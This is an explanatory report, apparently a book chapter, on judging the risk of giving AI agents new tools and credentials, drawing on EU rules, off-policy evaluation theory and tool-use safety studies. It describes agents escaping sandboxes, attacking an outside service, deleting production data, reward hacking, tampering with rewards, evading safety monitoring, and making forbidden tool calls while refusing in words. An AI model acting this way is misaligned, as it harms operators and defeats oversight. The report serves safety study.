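If an assessor lists an action as one that can be undone, they should also record how long undoing it would take. Railway recovered PocketOS's data, but the outage lasted more than 30 hours. The assessor should also note who would do the repair and whether the agent could reach the backups.

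### When a change calls for a new assessment

Sharkey and colleagues propose auditing every decision to expand an AI system's affordances, including decisions to add tools, distribute the system more widely, change its guardrails or move from offline to online training. Each audit would include a risk assessment, scenario planning and tests. A company that connects a new tool every week might find this unworkable, but the proposal allows lighter audits when a system's capabilities and affordances are modest. Stix and colleagues would also repeat the assessment at fixed intervals.

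Neither proposal has legal force, but the European Union's AI Act does. It imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced models. Recital 110 lists a model's autonomy and its access to tools among the factors that influence that risk.

The more detailed rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared to help providers comply with the Act. The chapter's list of model affordances and other sources of risk includes tools, other AI systems, computing power, physical systems, the level of human oversight and the number of users. The list does not mention credentials, money or memory by name, but it is explicitly open-ended.

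Providers that sign the Code agree to run light evaluations at trigger points, which they may define by changes in affordances. They also keep a Model Report, which explains to the Commission's AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. One example in the Code is a material change in affordances through "access to additional tools". Another is a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, which can be another developer's.

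If the provider makes such a change deliberately and offers it on the market, it must first complete the full risk assessment and the updated report. For other changes, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to do so. Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as for models whose capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed.

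The Code leaves two large gaps for someone deciding what access to give a system. It does not specify how many tools, or which ones, make a change material. It also applies to the providers of the most advanced models, not to their customers, so a business that gives its coding agent a database password has no duty under the Code to reassess anything.

### Do the EU rules cover internal tests?

The 2026 incidents happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to them. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service.

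*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, says Article 2(6) arguably covers only models that providers train and deploy internally for research alone. However, it accepts that experiments before release do not by themselves trigger the Act. That favours the companies when they test unreleased models, but the wording helps them less when a test involves a model already on the market, as OpenAI's did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

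The opposing argument is that a dangerous internal test could be evidence that a provider had failed in its duty to assess its models' risks properly. Recital 110 states that systemic risks can arise throughout a model's lifecycle, and signatories of the Code accept that their assessments should include development before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, attributes a version of this argument to people familiar with the Commission's plans who were interviewed by Bloomberg.

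The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, after reportedly finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission's first requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

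As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against either company. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing both companies' replies. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a developer cannot safely assume that calling a test "research" exempts it.

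### Why lists stay incomplete

A complete list would require knowing every flaw in every system the agent can interact with. Nobody could have listed the undiscovered vulnerabilities in OpenAI's package service, but an assessor could have recorded that the agents could send requests to a complicated service with its own internet connection. That would have been reason to suspect a route to the internet, even without knowing what the route was.

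Sharkey and colleagues explain that behavioral tests can show that a system can do something, but cannot conclusively show that it can't. Even if testers spend a week trying and failing to get an agent out of its sandbox, a more capable model or a longer run may succeed, so the list of reachable capabilities is a minimum.

Lists also go out of date without any change to the agent, for example when a colleague saves a password in a shared folder or another team gives its own agent a new tool. The model may change as well. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers models that would keep updating their parameters during use, gradually replacing the model that was assessed. It suggests requiring a new evaluation once such a model drifts past a set limit, but acknowledges that nobody has fully developed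 this idea and that leading models did not yet learn this way at scale in January 2026.

An inventory needs a date, an owner and a list of events that make it invalid. For each statement that an agent cannot do something, it should also record who checked the statement and how. Anthropic's prompts, for example, contained a false statement that an agent could not access the internet.

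## What a training record can say about an action that was never available

An inventory lists what a deployed agent could do with its new access. To predict what the agent will do, a developer can use its training record, which may contain millions of attempts with the actions taken and rewards earned. The record is good evidence about actions the agent has taken many times, but it contains no direct evidence about an action that the sandbox made impossible. The strength of any indirect evidence depends on how closely the new action resembles old ones.

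### Estimating a new policy from old data

Researchers often want to know how well a new policy would perform before they run it, because running it could be expensive or dangerous. One method, off-policy evaluation, starts from a log of decisions made by an older policy, μ. It then reweights each decision according to how much more or less often the new policy, π, would make it. If π would choose an action twice as often as μ did, each logged example of that action counts double. For n logged decisions, each with a state s, an action a and a reward r, the estimated average reward of π is:

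(1/n) × Σ [π(a | s) / μ(a | s)] × r

Suppose an older coding agent responded to failing tests by rewriting the code 80% of the time and asking an engineer 20% of the time. Rewriting earned an average reward of 0.6 and asking earned 0.9. A new version would do each half the time. We can calculate its average reward correctly without running it by weighting each recorded reward by the action's new probability divided by its old one. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for rewriting and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for asking, so the estimate is (0.8 × 0.625 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 2.5 × 0.9) = 0.75.

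Suppose the company also gives the new version a production database credential. The new version would then edit the live database 10% of the time and take each of the other two actions 45% of the time. The old agent never edited a live database, so the weight for that action is 0.1/0, which is undefined.

However, the software doing the calculation may not report an error. It adds up only the logged decisions, which include no live edits, so it returns (0.45 × 0.6) + (0.45 × 0.9) = 0.675. This gives every live edit a reward of zero. If live edits did enough damage to earn an average reward of −50, the true figure would be 0.675 − 5 = −4.325.

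Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that for single decisions, such as which product to recommend, the expected error of this method equals the expected reward from the actions missing from the log. Unlimited data does not remove this error. In their example, rewards range from −1 to 0, a good policy averages −0.1 and a bad one averages −0.7. The method counts unlogged actions as zero, the highest possible reward on this scale, so a learning algorithm may select the bad policy over the good one if the bad policy chooses unlogged actions at least 60% of the time.

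The coverage condition prevents this by requiring the old policy to have tried every action of interest often enough for the data to support an estimate. If the old policy chose an action once in 1,000 decisions and the new one would choose it once in 10, each logged example counts 100 times, so a few lucky results can dominate the estimate. In longer tasks, the weights multiply across steps, so a weight of 1.1 at each of 150 steps produces a combined weight of about 1.6 million.

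Coverage depends on the state as well as the action. An agent in a sandbox might have sent a thousand deletion requests that all failed because it had no valid token. The log would contain the command, but only in states where it could do no damage. An analyst who ignored the difference between states with and without a valid token would calculate an ordinary-looking weight and get a meaningless estimate. Found affordances, such as the token in the PocketOS accident, are especially likely to cause this mistake because the command is not new.

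Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies: forbidding the unlogged actions, predicting their rewards from similar actions, and considering only policies that rarely choose them. They found the third particularly effective. It suits a recommendation system, where an occasional bad choice does little harm. When an action affects a company's only copy of its records, even a rare bad choice could do too much harm, so forbidding the action is safer, although the company then loses any benefit from it.

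### Extrapolation error

The same gap in the data causes trouble when an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed dataset, which researchers call offline reinforcement learning. Many of these algorithms learn a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Training moves each estimate towards

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy would take there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

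The dataset may contain no example of a particular action in a particular state. A neural network still estimates the action's value, and the algorithm uses that estimate to update its estimates for earlier states. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistake extrapolation error. The error can be positive or negative, but a policy that picks the highest estimate tends to pick overestimates. If 100 untried actions are all worthless and their estimates scatter around zero, the policy will choose the one with the largest overestimate.

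In experiments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Fujimoto and colleagues trained two agents at the same time with the same algorithm and data. One agent collected the data by acting, while the other only learned from it and did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent learned from a million steps taken by an expert. It soon began to choose actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates grew out of control, and it failed to learn the task.

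An agent that can act in its environment can correct such errors. If it overrates an action, it tries the action, gets a lower reward than it predicted, and lowers its estimate. An agent restricted to a fixed dataset can't try the action, so it never gets that correction.

The errors can be enormous. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared predicted rewards with actual ones on three Hopper datasets. A common safeguard is to train several value networks and use the lowest estimate. On one dataset, this method overestimated the policy's value by about 26 trillion with two networks and by 885,000 with 20. Kumar and colleagues' own method, which lowers the values of actions that the dataset does not support, underestimated it by about 7.

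A 2020 tutorial, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warns that penalising values in this way tends to make them too low, which could lead an agent to reject a useful new action. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the underlying problem, which is that errors on unseen actions can push a policy towards those actions.

Fujimoto and colleagues identify one case in which the error disappears. If an action always has the same result in a given state, a dataset is enough to evaluate a policy exactly when it includes at least one example of every action the policy takes, in each state where the policy takes it. If results vary by chance, exact evaluation may need unlimited data.

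Coding agents usually learn by acting in a sandbox, so they can correct mistaken expectations about what it allows. If they never receive a production credential in training, they can't correct their expectations about using one, much as the offline agents couldn't correct theirs. A language model has at least read about production databases, so its expectations may be far more sensible than Hopper's. But it can correct them from experience only after deployment, and by then a mistake may have destroyed something.

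### Two policies with identical records

The problem extends beyond value estimates. Suppose an assessor is considering two possible policies for a coding agent. Policy A finishes tasks only by authorised means, while policy B uses any means available. When only authorised means exist, the two policies make the same choices.

Bayes' rule gives the assessor's odds after seeing the record:

odds of A against B afterwards = odds beforehand × P(record | A) / P(record | B)

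If training offered no unauthorised means, the record is equally probable under both policies, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the odds do not change. An assessor who began at 50:50 stays at 50:50 however many episodes the record contains.

This result holds only if B left no trace of looking for other means. In a real sandbox, B might search for passwords or try to reach a blocked address, and a record of those failed attempts would distinguish it from A. OpenAI's agent left this kind of evidence in May 2026 when it tried and failed to get online through the package store. Developers should log blocked attempts, and assessors should read those logs as well as the scores.

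The developer can also add episodes with a forbidden shortcut, such as a readable answer file that the agent has been told not to open. Suppose B would take the shortcut in 30% of these episodes and A never would. If the episodes are independent, the probability that B produces 20 clean ones is 0.7<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.0008. If the odds between A and B began even, 20 clean episodes would shift them to about 1,250 to 1 in favour of A. If the agent took the shortcut even once, that would rule A out.

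The strength of this evidence depends on the 30% figure. The table shows the effect of other rates, again starting from even odds.

| How often B takes the training shortcut | Probability of 20 clean episodes under B | Probability of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0008 | 0.08% |
| 10% | 0.12 | 11% |
| 3% | 0.54 | 35% |
| Never | 1 | 50% |

At a rate of 3%, the developer would need about 235 clean episodes to match the evidence from 20 episodes at 30%. In the last row, B ignores the training shortcut but would still misuse a production credential, so no number of clean episodes would be evidence against it.

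The calculation assumes that the shortcuts are comparable, meaning that a policy willing to use the real one would also take the training one at a known rate. An assessor can include doubt about this by adding a third policy, C, which never takes the training shortcut but would misuse the credential. Suppose the assessor gives A a probability of 50%, B 40%, and C 10%. After 20 clean episodes, B's probability is close to zero, but C's has risen to about 17%. More episodes of the same kind cannot reduce C's probability, so the developer needs episodes in which C would behave differently from A.

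Many things could make a shortcut in training a poor comparison for one at deployment. Opening an answer file may be much easier than finding a credential, or the agent may recognise the file as a test. The agent may also have less reason to cheat in training if it can finish the task honestly, whereas the deployed task is impossible without the credential. The arithmetic cannot show how far restraint in one setting carries over to another, but experiments on language models can.

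If the developer penalises the agent for opening the answer file, B becomes a poor way to earn reward and training will tend to remove it. But A and C both avoid the penalty, so the reward does not favour A over C.

In OpenAI's training records from before July 2026, agents took comparable shortcuts, such as the hidden software library. An assessor using this model would have had to reject policy A on that evidence, without waiting for an agent to find a real Hugging Face credential.

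### When agents learn to use actions they have never tried

Agents can sometimes use an unfamiliar action well on the first attempt. Jain, Szot and Lim (2020), in *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with four kinds of task:

- In CREATE, a physics puzzle with 12 tasks, the agent places tools such as ramps, trampolines and cannons to guide a ball to a goal. There are 2,111 tools.
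- In a stacking task, it builds a tower from a choice of 810 shapes.
- In a grid maze, it combines 1,024 movement sequences, each five steps long.
- In a simulated shop, it recommends products from a catalogue of 10,000.

They trained on about half of the actions in each task and divided the rest between tuning and the final test.

An ordinary policy network has one output for each action, so it has no output for a new tool. Jain and colleagues instead gave their policy a description of each available action. To describe a CREATE tool, they launched a test ball at it from many directions and speeds, and a neural network compressed the resulting paths into 128 numbers. The policy learned to score any such description in the current situation, so it could score a tool it had never used.

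Jain and colleagues compared their method with three simpler ones. One described each test of a tool separately and averaged the descriptions, another produced the description of an ideal tool and picked the closest match, and a third chose a familiar tool and substituted the most similar new one. Their method outperformed all three with unseen actions on the six main tasks. A standard policy trained from scratch on new tools needed about 3 million steps to perform as well as their policy did immediately.

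Part of the success came from limiting the policy's choices during training. In each episode it could choose from only a random subset of the training actions, so that it could not rely on a few of them. Without this restriction, the policy scored higher in training but did worse with new actions, so a high training score was a poor guide to how it would handle them.

Performance fell gradually as the test tools became less like the training tools. The policy still did reasonably well on three CREATE tasks with new classes of tool, such as fans and conveyor belts, though it fell further below its training performance. It performed poorly on the stacking task with new classes of shape.

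The method also needs a lot of information about each new action. Alchihabi, Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations*, repeated three CREATE tasks with only five to nine test-ball paths for each tool. They compared Jain and colleagues' method with a new one that also trains on artificial blends of known tools. The table gives the share of episodes in which the ball reached the goal.

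| Task | Paths per tool | Jain and colleagues' method | Alchihabi and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5 | 3% | 23% |
| Push | 9 | 5% | 21% |
| Navigate | 5 | 2% | 13% |
| Navigate | 9 | 0% | 16% |
| Obstacle | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Obstacle | 9 | 0% | 8% |

The new method was clearly better, though it succeeded in only 23% of episodes on Push with five paths. The artificial blends accounted for much of the improvement. Without them, the success rate fell to 7%.

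An agent can also learn about new actions by trying them. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2023) gave each action a new random label at every training step, so the model could not memorise what the labels meant and had to infer it from the history of actions and rewards in its context. The trained model could then handle sets of unfamiliar actions without any change to its parameters. In one grid task, it trained on 50 actions and performed well with all 125. An older model performed much worse when the researchers only shuffled the meanings of the 50 actions it knew. This approach works because a wrong move in a grid does almost no harm. An agent that tried a production credential to learn what it does could cause an outage.

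All these experiments measure competence. The agents had no forbidden tools, so the results do not show whether an agent would refrain from using one. If anything, the results are a reason for concern, because an agent that can use a new tool effectively without practice can also misuse it effectively.

### What similarity has to mean

Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019) write in *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* that there is "very little hope" of using past experience if new actions are completely arbitrary. They therefore assume that each action has a position in some underlying space, and that actions close together have similar effects. For two actions at positions e<sub>1</sub> and e<sub>2</sub>, the probabilities of reaching each next state differ in total by at most ρ times the distance between the positions. A small ρ means that effects change slowly as the distance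 between actions grows.

From this they derive a limit on how much reward an agent can lose by having only some of the possible actions:

loss ≤ γρε × R<sub>max</sub> / (1 − γ)²

R<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward for one step, and ε measures the widest gap between neighbouring available actions. If ρε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the agent loses at most 0.9 times R<sub>max</sub>, out of a range of 20 times R<sub>max</sub>. If γ is instead 0.99, as it might be for a longer task, the limit rises to 99 times R<sub>max</sub>, out of a range of 200 times R<sub>max</sub>. Small differences between actions can therefore add up over a long task and greatly weaken the guarantee.

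The distance between actions has to reflect their effects. In CREATE, two ramps at slightly different angles send a ball in slightly different directions, so the assumption that similar actions have similar effects largely holds. It often fails in software. A command that deletes a test database may differ by one word from one that deletes the production database, and the same command can do either depending on which credential is active. An assessor should therefore judge similarity by effects and targets, as in the inventory, rather than by wording.

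### When an agent does not know all its actions

So far the agent has known which actions it could choose, but it must first discover a found affordance. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) models this situation by adding a special "explore" action to the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning. Exploring may reveal an action that the agent did not know it had.

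The central quantity is D(j, t), the probability that the next exploration succeeds when j actions remain undiscovered and the previous t − 1 explorations in that state have failed. This probability can rise with t, as when someone feeling for the power button on a new phone rules out places it could be. It can also fall, as when someone looking for a mathematical proof becomes less hopeful with each failure.

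In one example, a single better action remains undiscovered and D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)². The first exploration succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9, and so on. The probability that t explorations all fail is

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1))

The chance that the agent has not found the better action is 75% after one exploration, about 55% after ten and just over 50% after a thousand. It never falls to 50%, so the agent has less than an even chance of finding that action, however long it explores.

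Halpern and colleagues prove, subject to some technical conditions, that no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal performance if the sum of D(1, t) over all t is finite and no single exploration is certain to succeed. If the sum is infinite, their algorithm URMAX eventually achieves near-optimal performance, even if it does not know how many actions exist. URMAX needs only polynomial time when the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of explorations, but the time can become exponential when the sum grows much more slowly.

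An agent might find a stray credential that lets it finish an otherwise impossible task. If each search has a constant 1% chance of finding the credential, the agent has a 63% chance of finding it within 100 searches and is almost certain to find it within 1,000. An agent that stops after a short training task may therefore never find it, while the same agent running overnight probably will. If the sandbox contains no such credential, the chance of finding one there is zero, so someone deciding what the agent can access can't use the training record to judge how easily it would find one elsewhere.

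The model leaves out some features of real agents. Its explore action never changes the state, but an agent guessing passwords can lock accounts or set off alarms. It has only one decision-maker, whereas OpenAI's agents told one another what they had found, so one discovery could serve hundreds of them. It also defines good performance entirely by reward, so an agent that discovers and uses a forbidden credential counts as a success if the reward is high enough.

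### Splitting a failure rate into factors

Discovery, choice and consequence can each prevent a failure, so it helps to estimate them separately. For a particular new action:

P(failure) = P(agent meets the action) × P(it chooses the action, once met) × P(harm follows, once chosen)

An agent meets an action when it knows about the action and could carry it out. Suppose a coding agent comes across a usable production credential in 2% of its tasks, uses it without authorisation in 5% of those cases, and causes harm in half of those uses. The failure rate is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or one task in 2,000. A company that runs 10,000 tasks a month should expect about five failures a month. In a sandbox with no such credential, the first factor is zero, so the failure rate is zero whatever the other two factors are.

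Training evidence bears on the three factors to different degrees.

Whether an agent encounters an action that was unavailable in training depends mainly on the deployed environment, including where people have left credentials and how long the agent runs. The training record offers some evidence, because it shows how often the agent searches unrelated files when it is stuck. Scanning the company's systems for exposed credentials would usually be more informative.

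**Choosing the action** is the factor that the training record can inform best, provided it includes comparable shortcuts. Without them, the record provides almost no evidence about this factor.

How much harm an action causes depends largely on backups, permissions and how quickly someone can reverse the action. A training record may show whether an agent copies something before deleting it, but not whether the company's real backups work.

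The second factor, the agent's willingness to use an action once it finds it, must come from tasks in which the agent does find the action. Suppose 90% of tasks are easy and the agent gets stuck on the other 10%. On easy tasks, it finds a credential 0.1% of the time and would use one 1% of the time. When stuck, it finds one 20% of the time and would use it 30% of the time. Averaged over all tasks, the rate of finding a credential is 2.09% and the willingness to use one is 3.9%, which multiply to about 0.08%. The true rate of unauthorised use is 0.6%, more than seven times higher, because the agent finds credentials mostly when it is stuck, which is also when it is most willing to use them. Tests made up mainly of easy tasks will not show this pattern.

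When an assessor has no comparable episodes, the cautious choice is to set the second factor to 1, which assumes the agent uses every credential it finds. With the earlier figures of 2% and 50% for the other two factors, the failure rate is at most one task in 100. The company can lower this limit by reducing those two factors directly. If it removed stray credentials until the agent met one in only 0.1% of tasks, and a delay on deletions cut the chance of harm to 5%, the limit would fall to one task in 20,000.

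## Which learned habits carry over to new tools

An agent is less likely to misuse a credential it has never held before if the restraint it learned elsewhere carries over. In language models, though, skill seems to carry over to new tools more readily than restraint does.

Restraint can mean refusing a harmful request, or not taking a forbidden shortcut during a legitimate task. Developers have long trained models to refuse, mostly in chat. The 2026 incidents mainly involved forbidden shortcuts.

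### Skill with unfamiliar tools

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, explains that a language model's ability to use an unfamiliar tool depends on understanding the tool's documentation, not on remembering the form of earlier calls. One of the survey's examples is ToolLLM, which performed well on a benchmark of software interfaces absent from its training.

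Practice with a tool in one subject can also help in others. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) describes training a model to use code by giving it only mathematics problems, with an emphasis on those where the tool was needed. It reports that the skill generalised broadly to other subjects.

Agents often try several unfamiliar tools before they find the right one. In *ToolCompass*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to group tools by function, so that experience with one tool guides the use of another that does a similar job. This reduces wasted attempts while still allowing useful ones, but it does not teach a model which tools are dangerous to try.

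*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested agents on tasks and interfaces similar to those in training, so it is unclear how well the agents' skills carry over to unfamiliar environments.

Safe use is harder to generalise. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) argues from theory and experiments that working out how to do a task safely can be inherently more complex than working out how to do it at all. For example, one command deletes old records from almost any database of the same type, but whether the deletion is safe depends on the backups, record-keeping laws and the requester's authority. A few examples may teach an agent the command without teaching it those conditions. The paper concludes that more safety training on a subset of tasks will not be enough.

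### Refusals in chat and refusals with tools

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, compared 100 harmful requests in chat with matching tasks in a web browser. For example, a chat request might be to write an email that tricks someone into revealing a social security number, and the browser task would be to send it. OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 12% of the requests in chat and 74% in the browser. After people reworded the browser tasks to get around refusals, it attempted 98%.

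Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85% of the malicious tasks in *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark for tool-using models. But most models refused less often when testers forced them to make a tool call.

In early 2026, models could still refuse a request in words while attempting it with tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models with simulated tools in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, using improper requests, many written to get around refusals. In one case, a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols while calling tools to retrieve and export the protected data. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs but attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7% of the runs where it refused in words.

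An instruction to check authorisation before each call helped every model. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of runs without the instruction and 73% with it.

Some of the apparent restraint came from models not using tools. Under neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs and the other models in 21% to 33%, but Claude used no tools in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. These figures are low partly because the scoring was strict. In most fields, it counted any call to a tool that read sensitive data as forbidden. Even so, a model that seems safe because it rarely uses tools may lose that advantage when a developer trains it to use them more.

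*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 384 harmful requests. For the requests each model refused in chat, the paper measured how often the model made an unsafe tool call when given a matching request and suitable tools. The last two columns of the table show how a safety reminder in the instructions changed that rate.

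| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal, all instructions | Neutral instructions | Safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Command R has the lowest rates, but it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The tool versions of the requests also named particular tools, so the wording may explain part of the gap. These models are fairly small, and some are old by late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about the strongest models.

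In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused openly malicious requests to its coding agent much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but it also refused legitimate requests more often. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

### Why tools weaken refusals

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, traced much of the effect to the way developers describe tools. With the same requests, the small model Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful ones in chat and 3% as an agent. They then measured how clearly the model's internal activity separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

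- The score was 0.93 in chat and stayed there when they added a description of the agent's role.
- Instructions on how to use tools lowered it to 0.89, and descriptions of the tools lowered it to 0.74.
- A chat prompt padded to a similar length scored 0.92, so length was not the main cause.
- Rewriting the tool descriptions as plain text restored the score to 0.89. Keeping the usual structured format but replacing the words with nonsense left it at 0.78.

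Two other models showed a similar pattern. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use may teach models to associate the structured format with taking action. If they are right, even a harmless new tool could make an agent less likely to refuse to misuse the tools it already has.

A safeguard that first evaluates each request using plain-text tool descriptions raised the average refusal rate across four models from 24% to 71%.

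Format is only part of the explanation. Gupta and colleagues found that an internal signal associated with refusal weakened in four of their five models when tools were available. Restoring the signal prevented 13% to 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from calling tools at all.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, proposes two further causes: the harmful request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate, and the model concentrates on reporting what the tools found. Repeating the original request and image before the final answer partly restored refusals.

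Whether a learned habit carries over also depends on the harness. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of the harmful tasks in its tests under an ordinary set-up. When the researchers added an explicit safety-reasoning step and made refusal an available action, both models refused more than 90% of the harmful tasks and still completed nearly all the harmless ones. The models could evidently recognise many harmful tasks, but the ordinary set-up did not lead them to refuse.

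### Harm that nobody asks for

A request that looks harmless can still lead to harm. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 office tasks in which the danger appears only when the agent combines facts from different screens. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. One page gives the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another shows that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C.

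The study tested 11 models, several with reasoning switched on and off. Apart from two specialised computer-use agents, the open-weight and lower-cost commercial models completed the harmful action in 18% to 92% of runs. When the user's instruction included one sentence stating the hazard, the range fell to 1% to 22%. The models almost always opened the page that contained the decisive fact. A recent DeepSeek model wrote down the conflict before confirming the booking in more than 80% of its harmful runs.

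Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol were much more cautious. In the five configurations tested, they caused harm in at most 3.6% of runs, but three of those configurations completed only 24% to 66% of the harmless versions of the tasks. GPT-6.1-sol at low effort had the best balance, causing harm in 3.6% of runs and completing 84% of the harmless tasks.

Zhou and colleagues also replaced the safety limits with budget limits, and agents overlooked the budget limits slightly more often. Part of the problem is therefore that agents are generally weak at acting on facts they find on a screen, and this weakness may disappear in better models.

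Agents also stopped far more often when a warning appeared in the user's instruction than when the same sentence appeared on a screen. A company that gives an agent a database credential should therefore put the limits on its use in the agent's instructions, not just in a document that the agent may open.

Harm can also build up over several requests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a founder was closing a company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved and removed the payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In another run, it recognised the problem and would not send the notice. The researchers were searching for failures, so this example doesn't show how often they happen.

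### Habits learned from flawed training tasks

Nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so training them to refuse harmful requests might not have stopped them. The attack more likely came from reward hacking, which means earning reward in training in a way the designers did not intend.

Rewarding a behavior can teach a model something broader or narrower than its designers wanted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Similarly, a coding agent rewarded for exploiting a faulty test might learn a trick that works only on that test, or a general tendency to do whatever raises the score.

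Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the company deliberately trained a model on flawed tasks from 80 of its own training environments. Models had cheated in some of these environments during real training runs, and reviewers had found that others were open to cheating. The resulting model strongly pursued high scores and was willing to take potentially harmful actions to get them.

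In the tests, the trained model used tools that another language model simulated, so none of its actions had real effects. It broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated companies and tampered with its own reward. It also gave bioweapons advice to satisfy a grader and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring so it could cheat.

Anthropic also ran the cybersecurity simulations on the same model before this training and on several public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. In Anthropic's later, simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, a model trained to reward hack carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did.

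The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that this training changed the model's behavior in situations it had not practised. Anthropic would need a third version, trained on repaired copies of the same 80 environments, to separate the effect of cheating from the effect of more training. The experiment also used a much higher share of flawed tasks than normal training does. In a month-long review in spring 2026, Anthropic flagged just over 10% of its production environments for faults that included reward hacking and broken tasks.

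Habits also spread in ordinary training, in milder forms. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that did not mention one. It had apparently learned this in other environments whose prompts included a reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

Results from other researchers are mixed:

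- *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found some wider misbehavior in the small open model Olmo-7b after it learned to cheat.
- *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* found no such extreme behavior in a model trained with reinforcement learning. However, that model rarely succeeded at cheating, so this was a weak test of whether cheating spreads.
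- EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that early attempts to produce cheating in Qwen 3 models through reinforcement learning failed.

Retraining a misaligned model to behave well in chat may not make it behave well with tools. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites a study in which standard training from human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. The paper distinguishes two things that chat tests don't establish: whether good behavior survives the addition of tools and other software, and whether it survives in real situations. It adds that nobody yet knows how large the difference usually is. After retraining a model that has misbehaved, a developer should therefore retest it with tools.

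### Training tasks that reward stopping

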